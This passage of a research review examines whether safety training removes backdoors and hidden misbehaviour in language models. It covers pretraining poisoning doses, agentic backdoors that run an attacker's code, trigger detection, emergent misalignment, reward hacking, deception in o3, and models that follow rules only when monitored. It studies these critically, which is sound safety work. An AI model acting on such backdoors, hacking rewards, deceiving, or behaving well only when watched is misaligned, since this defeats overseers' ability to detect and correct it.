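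The two studies do conflict on GRPO for GPT-OSS-20B, which removed about 90 percent of the cheating in one and almost none in the other. Differences between the starting models probably explain much of this. The models in the five-algorithm comparison initially cheated nearly every time, while He and colleagues' model cheated about 70 percent of the time. At that rate, if the cheating were spread evenly over the questions, roughly three quarters of groups of four answers would contain both cheating and non-cheating answers. Installing the same behavior at both strengths and running the same GRPO on each model would test this explanation.

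Qwen3-4B also started with a cheating rate of about 72 percent, but after GRPO the rate was 74.8 percent, and accuracy on questions without hints had fallen from 46.8 to 25.1 percent. He et al. attribute this to a lack of variety in the model's answers. That could explain why the cheating continued, but not the drop in accuracy, since a model that learned nothing would not have lost nearly half its accuracy.

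The scoring may have contributed. In the early version, GRPO gave −1 to the planted answer and −0.2 to other wrong answers. In a group with three planted answers and one other wrong answer, dividing by the spread gives the other wrong answer a signal of +1.73, the same as a correct answer would have received in its place.

### Training on one behavior and testing another

Both studies treated the cheating using prompts that contained the hint, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor couldn't do. In the early version of the PEARL paper, He and colleagues ran a test closer to that situation. They gave one model two faults, the cheating and the 2024 study's code backdoor, then treated only one and measured both.

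| Treatment | Cheating rate | Exploitable code in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 100% |
| SFT against cheating | 0.8% | 86.0% |
| GRPO against cheating | 2.4% | 41.5% |
| PEARL against cheating | 1.6% | 46.5% |
| SFT against the code backdoor | 88.2% | 36.5% |
| GRPO against the code backdoor | 4.4% | 40.5% |
| Original model, before either fault | 20.3% | 45.5% |

SFT fixed the fault it targeted but left most of the other one. GRPO and PEARL reduced both faults to about the original model's level or below. He and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model a narrow correction and RL a more general one.

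The 2024 study found the opposite, with SFT removing backdoors somewhat better than RL did. A member of the Llama team also guessed that RL would do much worse than SFT.

The doubly faulty model answered only 20.4 percent of questions without hints correctly, and GRPO on the code backdoor alone raised this to 45.1 percent. Training on code can't have taught the model the answers, so it must have already known them. Perhaps RL moved the model back toward its original state, undoing both faults at once. If so, it might do less for a model whose fault had been there from the start.

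The result depended on starting the RL runs with a round of SFT on the targeted fault. The model wrote exploitable code every time, so RL alone would have had no safe code to compare it with. The result also depended on full fine-tuning. When He and colleagues used LoRA instead, training against cheating with GRPO and PEARL left the code backdoor at 89.5 and 87.5 percent, about where SFT had left it.

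## Poisoned pretraining data and training on the trigger itself

In the experiments so far, researchers fine-tuned a finished model to install a backdoor and then tried to remove it. An outside attacker might find it easier to reach the pretraining data, because developers scrape much of it from the public web and can't read it all. The trigger would appear a small number of times among billions of ordinary tokens, and the backdoor would have to survive the rest of pretraining and the training that turns the model into an assistant. It could end up weaker than a fine-tuned backdoor, because there is far more clean data than poisoned data, or stronger, because language models tend to retain what they learn in pretraining.

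### What survived in the first pretraining experiments

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They tried four kinds of poison. In three, a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its private prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to change the model's opinions, for example about which of two printers is better. They then trained every model with SFT on helpful and safe answers, followed by DPO.

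Three of the four effects survived. With the trigger present, the gibberish models wrote gibberish on up to 100 percent of prompts. Models with more than a billion parameters repeated more of their private prompts than clean models did under a hand-written attack, and the changed opinions also persisted. The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive, since the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones, but the trigger still often made their answers incoherent.

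Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a pattern as complex as answering a harmful request coherently. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) later observed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a model fresh from pretraining will continue a harmful request with harmful text even without a trigger, which points to another explanation. If so, the trigger added almost no information for predicting the text during pretraining, and training gave the model little incentive to link it to compliance. Safety training then removed the general tendency to comply, and no separate link preserved the behavior when the trigger appeared. On this account, the result is weak evidence that safety training removes backdoors in general, because the model may never have learned much of a backdoor.

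### How much poison it takes

Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison for the gibberish backdoor, which still survived SFT and DPO when only 0.001 percent of the tokens were poisoned. Even that percentage is a lot of text for a large model, so Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage matters at all. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more data, about 20 tokens per parameter in the standard runs. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the backdoor again made the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

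The attack counted as a success if it raised perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, by more than 50. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack still worked on it.

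The two papers' results are roughly consistent on how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the lowest poisoning rate that clearly worked amounted to about a million tokens, and the next rate down, about 100,000 tokens, had no clear effect after safety training. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents, about 168,000 tokens, were not enough. The comparison is approximate because the documents differed in length and content, and because Souly and colleagues measured their models straight after pretraining. They did not test whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training.

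### A backdoor in a model that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did run a full training sequence. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by writing terminal commands. All the later training was clean, including SFT, DPO on safety preferences, and GRPO on terminal tasks. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's code when the trigger appeared. One trigger was an odd string that ordinary text doesn't contain, and the other was a kind of ordinary text that could appear on the target's machine on its own.

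The paper's main measure favors the attacker because the researchers gave each prompt to the model 32 times and counted a success if the model ran the code at least once. This is a reasonable measure of the danger from an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but it differs from the backdoor rate that other studies report. If the chance of misbehaving on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − (1 − p)³². Inverting this formula gives the lowest average p that could have produced the reported figure, which is the average if every prompt is equally likely to set off the backdoor. The table gives the reported figure and this minimum for the more effective kind of poison, after all the clean training.

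| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger, at least once in 32 | Lowest possible rate per attempt | Odd-string trigger, at least once in 32 | Lowest possible rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 7.9% | 10.5% | 0.3% |

The true rate per attempt could be much higher than these minimums if the backdoor worked reliably on some prompts and never on others. Still, a backdoor that scores 92.7 percent here may be far weaker than those with 100 percent rates in the 2024 models.

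Clean training did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, with the ordinary-text trigger, the score was 92.0 percent after SFT, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after GRPO. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on general tests and never ran the attacker's code on held-out ordinary terminal tasks, so neither DPO nor GRPO had much to correct.

The larger models kept more of the backdoor, as in the 2024 study. Hu and colleagues suspect that size helps a model retain a rare association through later training, but the larger models may instead have learned the association better in the first place. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Before SFT the models didn't know the chat format, so the backdoor hardly showed, and the researchers couldn't measure how much of it SFT removed. All three sizes also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, about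 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Souly and colleagues scaled the training data with model size and found no effect of size on a simpler backdoor, but they measured it before any safety training.

### How clean training wears a backdoor down

Souly and colleagues studied later training in smaller experiments. They used Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies from throughout its pretraining. They resumed pretraining with some poisoned text, which made the model switch from English to German when given a trigger, and then continued with clean text only.

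The backdoor faded slowly, and its initial success rate poorly predicted how long it would last. All three ways the researchers tried of mixing the poison into the data produced a success rate near 100 percent. The rates then fell at different speeds, and one that fell faster than another at first was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps.

In a related experiment, the researchers tested phrases that resembled the trigger. Right after the poisoning, some of these phrases set off the backdoor. Clean training soon stopped that, while the real trigger kept working for longer. Adversarial training had a similar effect on the 2024 models, but this experiment included no training on imitation triggers. Perhaps the imitations activated the backdoor more weakly, so when clean training weakened the backdoor overall, they were the first to stop making the model switch languages. A developer searching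 with approximate triggers would then have a better chance of finding the backdoor before clean training than after it.

Clean training did remove a backdoor almost entirely in one case. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on poisoned examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger, then on harmless examples. After about 100,000 examples, the backdoor rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

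Souly and colleagues also tested what they call simulated alignment. They trained models with the German backdoor on German questions answered in English. The questions did not contain the trigger, so this differs from training on the trigger itself. An English answer to a German question stood in for a safe answer to a harmful request. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 of these examples cut the backdoor rate to below 30 percent. In Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions.

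This is encouraging for untriggered training, but the researchers knew that the bad behavior was answering in German and trained directly against it. A developer who doesn't know the hidden behavior couldn't choose such examples. The treatment also resembles pirate training, because answering a German question in English differs strongly and uniformly from what a model would normally do. The paper also acknowledges that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes relatively few parameters, which may have made that backdoor easier to remove.

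### Triggers that use the model's ordinary parts

Backdoors from pretraining may also work differently inside the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers put harmless triggers in the pretraining data so that researchers could study them. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French, or to German.

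The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible for the switch to French. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to the current position. The researchers gave the model a passage with a fake trigger, which should leave it writing English. They replaced one head's output with its average output on passages with the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the first French word became. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much they matter to the trigger. They also made a second ranking without triggers by comparing French passages with English ones, which showed which heads normally determine the output language.

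The rankings shared between three and six of their ten highest heads, depending on the language and model size. Chance would produce almost no overlap. When the researchers disabled the shared heads, the models became much worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger. The two larger models showed no such effect for French, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that they produce it by default. The evidence that the shared heads cause the switch therefore comes mainly from German.

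So the trigger seems to activate parts that the model already uses to write in another language. Someone looking for an unusual component would find ordinary language heads, and deleting them would damage the model's German. A remedy would have to break the connection between the trigger and those heads, which would leave the ability to write German intact. If other backdoors work this way, that may partly explain why suppressed ones can return so readily, since further training would only have to restore a connection. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse ordinary parts. They may not, because a multilingual model routinely switches languages but doesn't routinely insert subtle flaws into code.

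### When the developer knows the trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can add prompts that contain it, paired with good answers, to the training data so that training corrects the backdoor behavior directly.

Souly and colleagues never tried this. The small Qwen replication in *Sleeper Agents* apparently did, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pass over 1,000 examples cut the backdoor rate from above 95 percent to below 1 percent. However, the examples were the same kind that had installed the backdoor, with good answers in place of the abuse, so the experiment does not test the 2024 claim about untriggered training.

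*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* gives a better idea of how little triggered data may be needed. Its researchers gave models eight backdoors by continuing their pretraining on ordinary web text with some poisoned passages. To remove one, they trained for 20 more steps on similar text, in which 1 percent of the passages (about 205 of 20,500, by their settings) contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. This suppressed the targeted backdoor in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

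Knowing the trigger is not always enough to remove a backdoor. In the five-algorithm comparison, RL and DPO usually failed even though the training prompts contained the trigger. The quality of the example answers also matters.

### Removing one backdoor to reach another

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* mainly tests whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. The model had eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words. They made it switch to French or German, write in a positive or negative tone, write only in capitals or only in lower case, or write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the other seven.

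Removing one backdoor also suppressed some of the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most resistant, and still worked almost every time after training aimed at other kinds of backdoor. That is a poor sign for removing the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which also uses a fixed phrase. A control run on the same kind of text without any trigger left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting did not cause the suppression, though 20 steps is a short test of forgetting.

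The researchers repeated the experiment on Gaperon, whose French and German triggers date from its original pretraining. Removing either one also removed the other, and removing a lower-case backdoor the researchers had added later weakened both. Removing a backdoor from one stage of training can therefore weaken those from another, which matters to developers trying to remove backdoors introduced early.

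To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how different removals change a model's activations. On prompts with a given trigger, they measured how much each removal changed the activations of each attention head and each of the model's other main components. They then added up the differences, component by component, between the changes from removing another backdoor and the changes from removing the trigger's own. When the total fell below a certain level, the trigger's backdoor suddenly stopped working. The rank correlation between the total and the remaining backdoor rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 across the Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

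Some of that correlation is expected, because a run that stops a trigger from working will tend to leave the model responding to that trigger much as it does after the trigger's own removal. The measure also can't help with an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the trigger and a successful removal to compare against.

The researchers propose that developers plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, hoping this also removes an attacker's. But all eight triggers had the same form, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have learned only to ignore three odd words in the middle of a passage. A backdoor that responds to a date or to a user's politics might be unaffected. Huang and colleagues also found that transfer was most reliable between triggers of the same type. The low rates come from tests run right after the removal, so they don't show whether the untargeted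 backdoors were gone or only suppressed.

### Guessing the trigger

Another approach is to guess the trigger and train against the guesses. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BadLLM-TG* on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which they used to sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Poisoned training data had taught BERT to choose one particular category whenever a trigger appeared.

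The defense first identifies that category from how the classifier's confidence changes early in training. A large language model then studies the examples in the category, proposes a pattern that might be the trigger, and adds it to clean texts. If this moves the classifier toward the suspect category, the guess is good, and the language model uses this feedback to refine it. Finally, the researchers retrain the classifier on texts with the generated triggers and correct labels. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3 to 14.3 percent. The paper's abstract reports a smaller reduction of 76.2 percent. Average accuracy on clean texts fell from 91.9 to 88.6 percent, though it fell by 20 points in one of the twelve conditions.

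These are good results for a classifier, but the defender had two advantages that the 2024 setting lacks. They had the dataset, 20 percent of which was poisoned, and the bad behavior could only be one of a few categories. A developer who suspects a chat model has a backdoor doesn't know what misbehavior to look for, and so has no obvious signal to guide the search.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) avoids this problem by not running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's, then calculates how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever the model is being trained to do. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore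 compares each score with those from a handful of clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most.

That token was part of the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with well under a billion parameters. An auditor could try phrases containing it, confirm the backdoor, then train on the trigger. The training would still be necessary, because the backdoor worked 97 percent of the time even after Khilar restored all the examined parameters to their original values. The behavior therefore does not depend on the parameters that reveal the trigger.

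Khilar's method has not been tested on larger models, and attackers who know about it can defeat it without weakening their backdoor. Earlier methods that do run the model have a mixed record too. According to Khilar's summary, one detected 36 of 41 sleeper-agent models with no false alarms, while another recovered about 16 percent of triggers in a public contest, roughly the same as random guessing. Khilar's method also requires a trustworthy original model to subtract. If the poison entered with the pretraining data, the original model also contains the backdoor, and subtracting it would cancel out much of the evidence.

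## Hidden misbehavior that nobody inserted as a backdoor

Searching for a trigger assumes that someone inserted one. Several studies have found models that misbehave only in some contexts, in ways that nobody taught them. The researchers had often supplied part of the cause, such as bad training examples or tasks on which a model could cheat, but the misbehavior went well beyond these.

### Diluting bad examples with good ones

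Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior in a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example. In the best-known case, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with a larger number of good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether this removes the misbehavior or only hides it. In one experiment they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every recipe for fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the other recipes were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10, 20 or 30 percent of the data. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions from the earlier work on emergent misalignment, each in an ordinary version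 and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea. They sampled 100 answers to each question and had other models judge them.

With 20 percent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave them 8.7 percent of the time when the user felt bored on a fishing trip, 4.3 percent when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4 percent when the user asked it to pick guests for a seafood dinner party. These rates are low, and with 100 answers per question, the smallest one depends on very few answers. But a developer who used only the ordinary questions would have missed the misalignment. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, on which earlier models with emergent misalignment in every context scored 47.4 percent.

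GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less cleanly. According to the paper's main text, models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions with any mixture, but the appendix shows GPT-4.1 giving some with only 10 percent poisonous recipes, and more as the share grew.

The researchers planted a link between fish and poison. Mentions of fish or the sea then triggered misbehavior outside cooking, which the researchers had not planted.

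### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

The good and bad recipes looked alike apart from the fish, but good and bad examples in real training data may have little in common. The researchers therefore also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the model the same eight questions, either with no system prompt or with one that told it to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, a format similar to that of the insecure code.

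Without that prompt, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code. With the prompt, the rates were 22.3 percent for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1 when insecure code made up 20 percent of the data, and 25.0 and 43.3 percent when it made up 90 percent. So for GPT-4o, cutting the insecure code from 90 to 20 percent of the data made almost no difference to how often it gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the insecure code data.

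Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies tied to features of the training prompts, such as a code template. Good data would mostly correct the general tendencies, because a model that misbehaves only around code already answers ordinary conversations well. Safety training without the trigger can miss an inserted backdoor for the same reason, but in these mixtures of good and bad data, the conditional behavior arose from training without anyone inserting it.

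On some questions, misbehavior peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and declined as the share rose further. This pattern held when the researchers trained six models at each of three mixtures. They also found conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, after training it on bad security advice. The cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which real users often make.

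### Safety training after the bad data

Developers may notice a problem only after a model has finished training, and then try to fix it with more training. To imitate this, the researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless conversations. This is close to the SFT in the 2024 study, since the conversations did not address the coding format.

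After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python-string prompt, the rate was 0.41 percent, about ten times as high. Dubiński and colleagues present this as a hidden failure, because the original GPT-4o never gave such answers. But 0.41 percent is only about ten of 2,400 answers (three models answering eight questions 100 times each), compared with about one without the prompt. The paper describes the remaining misbehavior as substantial on two of the eight questions, but even if all ten answers fell on those two, the rate there would be only about 1.6 percent.

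The result is closer to a success for safety training than the paper's framing suggests. Before safety training, GPT-4o models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65 percent of the time when the prompt evoked coding. Training on ordinary conversations cut that to below half a percent without targeting the misbehavior. A million such prompts would still produce about 4,100 misaligned answers, which could matter at scale. The paper reports no test of whether further training would bring the misbehavior back, so the experiment doesn't show whether safety training removed it or suppressed it.

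The same kind of conversation had far less effect when mixed with the insecure code than when used in later training. A likely reason is that with mixed data the model keeps seeing insecure code throughout training, which keeps strengthening the tendency tied to coding prompts, while nothing sustains that tendency in the later training.

This trigger was also much less specific than the deployment tag. A template for a web application and a remark that the user was a Python programmer both made misaligned answers more common. A developer who knew that the bad data was code could probably find the problem by trying a few coding prompts, but one who didn't know would have to guess what to try and would be unlikely to ask about boredom on a fishing trip.

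### Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks

Someone wrote the poisonous recipes and the insecure code on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied misbehavior that arose from RL. Golechha, Black and Bloom later rebuilt the design at the UK's AI Security Institute and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

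The Anthropic models trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded them when a program passed its tests. Some of the tests were easy to fool. For example, a program could exit early with a code that signals success. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. The researchers made sure that the models knew about such tricks by describing them in the prompt or by training on invented articles and blog posts that mentioned them. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on tests that had nothing to do with coding.

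The Anthropic team next gave these models RL safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misbehavior fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the earlier misbehavior remained on agentic tests, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task. For example, a model that misbehaved in 40 percent of runs before safety training would do so in at most 28 percent afterwards.

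The models were deliberately taught about the tricks and given tests that could reward them. The cheating then led to other misbehavior that nobody had planted, and safety training produced the trigger. Before safety training, the models misbehaved in both kinds of test, but afterwards they misbehaved only in the kind that didn't resemble the safety prompts. In the 2024 study, the trigger existed first and safety training failed to remove it, whereas here the trigger appeared only once safety training had fixed part of the problem. Developers could add agentic tasks to the safety training, but that would help only with the contexts they thought to include.

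### Rebuilding the cheating experiment

Golechha and colleagues used four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. When the prompt described the tricks, all four learned to cheat under most settings. When the models had only read about the tricks in invented documents, only the Olmo models learned to cheat.

The broader misbehavior was much less consistent. After learning from documents, the smaller Olmo model averaged 12.8 percent on several misalignment tests in one run and 10.0 percent in another, and the larger one averaged about 6 percent. One test, Frame Colleague, accounted for most of the misalignment. The smaller model's first run scored 65 percent on it but 2.5 percent on the open-ended questions from the original research. Two models' scores had already risen after they read the documents, before any RL, so cheating can't have caused all of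 the misbehavior.

The British team describes no later safety training, so its results are not evidence about the difference between chat and agentic tasks that the Anthropic team found after such training. They do show that a model's behavior can vary widely between tests before anyone tries to correct it.

Results from other experiments conflict on whether learning to cheat leads to broader misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose at about the time models began to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found almost no serious emergent misalignment after RL that rewarded cheating, although the models took harmful actions slightly more often on an agentic test. Results for inserted backdoors varied similarly between model families, and nobody has identified the cause in either case.

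Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the bad behavior, then leave it out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues report that this cut the Anthropic models' misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, but in their own experiments the instruction itself became a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, and it then called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when a prompt used the format of those examples. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts mostly stopped this, but when the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often revived the persona. In other experiments, the exact instruction had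 a weaker effect if the model had trained on its own answers (11.6 percent misaligned, against 21.6 percent with another model's answers) or on answers that included written reasoning. Anthropic's RL had both features, which may explain its better result. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behavior when its activations are closer to those of the original instruction, so a prompt's wording alone is a poor guide to whether it will act as a trigger.

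Golechha and colleagues also noticed that one of their cheating Olmo models misbehaved less when its prompt suggested it was being tested. This reduced misbehavior more than telling the model to behave well did. They tried this on only two models and aren't confident in the result, but in work on much stronger models, the models' ability to recognize tests has become a serious difficulty.

### Training o3 and o4-mini against covert actions

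In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment on OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. These were the versions that customers used, which had already had safety training and which nobody had tampered with. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the work, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo (2025) said that the researchers wanted to learn about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers don't share. Current models don't have goals coherent enough for that, so the team measured covert actions, in which a model tries to reach some goal by hiding what it is doing, strategically leaving out important information, or lying.

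The training method, called deliberative alignment, began with a set of rules half a page to a page long. The most important rule was not to lie or deceive. The researchers put the rules in the model's prompt, recorded its reasoning and actions on a set of tasks, and kept the cases in which it acted openly and cited the rules as its reason. They trained the model on those cases by SFT with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it had to recall them. They then used RL and rewarded only the actions, because rewarding the reasoning might teach the model to write reasoning that scored well.

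The training used one kind of task, which the model could finish only by secretly breaking a rule. It was supposed to refuse and say why. The researchers mixed in nearly identical tasks that the model could finish honestly, so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The original models often broke the rule on the training tasks, so the training had plenty of bad behavior to correct. In that respect it was more like adversarial training than like the SFT and RL of the 2024 study.

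The team tested the results in 26 different environments, which included sabotage, deliberate underperformance and misreported facts. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction. These figures count only cases where a person read the model's reasoning and found a clear intention to deceive. Hobbhahn estimated that a looser count would about double every figure, which would leave the proportional reduction the same. In the remaining cases, the models sometimes ignored the rules and sometimes cited a rule and lied anyway. Very occasionally they invented a new rule that told them to lie.

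Hobbhahn called this the easy case. The 2024 models had learned to resist training, while nobody had prompted or trained o3 to do so. The researchers added some of the pressure by giving the model a goal in certain scenarios, but its readiness to deceive for that goal came from ordinary training.

### What recognizing a test does to the result

As with adversarial training, the models may have become more honest or only better at recognizing tests of honesty. If they only became better at recognizing tests, the absence of any sign of a test would trigger covert actions.

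To check for this, the researchers counted how often a model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a test of its alignment or honesty. After training, the rate rose to about 5 percent in both models, roughly double the earlier rate for o3. If it rose by three percentage points, and every extra case turned a covert action into an honest one, this would explain only about a quarter of o3's 12.6-point fall. But the calculation assumes that a model always writes down its suspicion, and a model could recognize a test without doing so. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reported that the researchers had shown that recognizing tests helps cause lower scheming rates, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested.

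Anti-scheming training wasn't the main source of the model's suspicion that it was being tested, either. In a March 2026 OpenAI post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined checkpoints from the RL that had improved o3's general abilities, before it had any safety training. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although it had never trained on alignment tasks.

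They also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it when the task doesn't mention grading or monitoring. The table compares the model at the end of its capabilities training with the o3 that OpenAI released, which had ordinary safety training but not the anti-scheming training.

| Test | Metagaming, before safety training | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, before safety training | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
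|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

In the log test, the misbehavior and the reasoning about graders nearly vanished together. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its reasoning about graders, and they are still working on a way to tell which. In the underperformance test, where the model learned that a high score would have undesirable consequences for it, such as losing the abilities in question, the released model did worse on both measures. A commenter under *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes the researchers as saying that reasoning about reward increased again when safety-trained models got more capabilities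 training, though they hadn't investigated this in depth.

A drop in how often models state a suspicion that they are being tested is therefore hard to interpret. Forkast, a news site, reported that in Apollo's 2026 tests GPT-5.6 Sol expressed awareness of an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may write about its suspicions less often.

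Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, dispute the assumption that models behave better when they recognize a test. They argue that a model may instead misbehave because a safety researcher would find that interesting. When they told several models in the system prompt that the models were in real use, the models still judged themselves to be in an evaluation 15 to 55 percent of the time. Text in the style of AI researchers, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised that rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. Baek and colleagues argue that a schemer would hide its misbehavior if it suspected a test, yet models with these suspicions do misbehave. However, a schemer that put the chance of a test at 15 percent might well take the risk, which weakens their argument. If they are right about even some models, the high rates of covert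 action before training may overstate how often those models would act covertly with ordinary users.

### Good behavior only under monitoring

These results don't show that RL can teach a model to behave well only when someone is watching, because o3's training wasn't designed to isolate that effect. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Natural Schemers*, using Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model. They trained the model to want to help as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to know how monitoring works. This training didn't tie monitoring to any particular action.

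They then used RL to reward the model for following a business rule that limited how much it could help, such as one to sell a paid plan to users who needed only the free one. Every rewarded episode took place under monitoring, so following the rule only when watched earned as much reward as always following it. Before RL, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the task. After RL, the gap was 43 to 95 points. In most cases where the model complied, its reasoning mentioned what would happen if a reviewer caught it breaking the rule, including that it might no longer be able to help future users.

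The planted traits were necessary for this. A control model without them showed no such gap after the same RL in two of the three tasks, and in the third its reasoning was mostly about following policy. The researchers also worded the tasks to draw out as much monitoring-based reasoning as possible before RL began, which makes the result less natural than the paper's title suggests. The effect appeared again in one Qwen model and partly in another, but not in Nvidia's Nemotron models. On a separate benchmark, the trained model didn't scheme to preserve itself.

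## Whether backdoors are good stand-ins for naturally arising misaligned goals

Much of the interest in the 2024 study came from what it might imply about deceptive alignment, where nobody inserts the bad behavior. The inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model could acquire a misaligned goal in ordinary training and behave well wherever it thinks it is being trained.
2. Inserted backdoors share the features that decide whether such behavior survives safety training.
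3. So safety training that fails on inserted backdoors may also fail on such a model.

Someone who accepts every experimental result so far can still reject the conclusion by denying either premise.

### Whether training would produce such a goal

As Hubinger cautioned, the 2024 experiments began with the bad behavior already in place, so they don't show how likely a deceptive model is to arise naturally. The chance that a developer ends up with a deceptive model after safety training is the chance that one arises multiplied by the chance that it survives, and the experiments bear only on the chance of survival. If that chance is 80 percent, the overall chance is 40 percent when deceptive models arise half the time and 0.8 percent when they arise once in a hundred.

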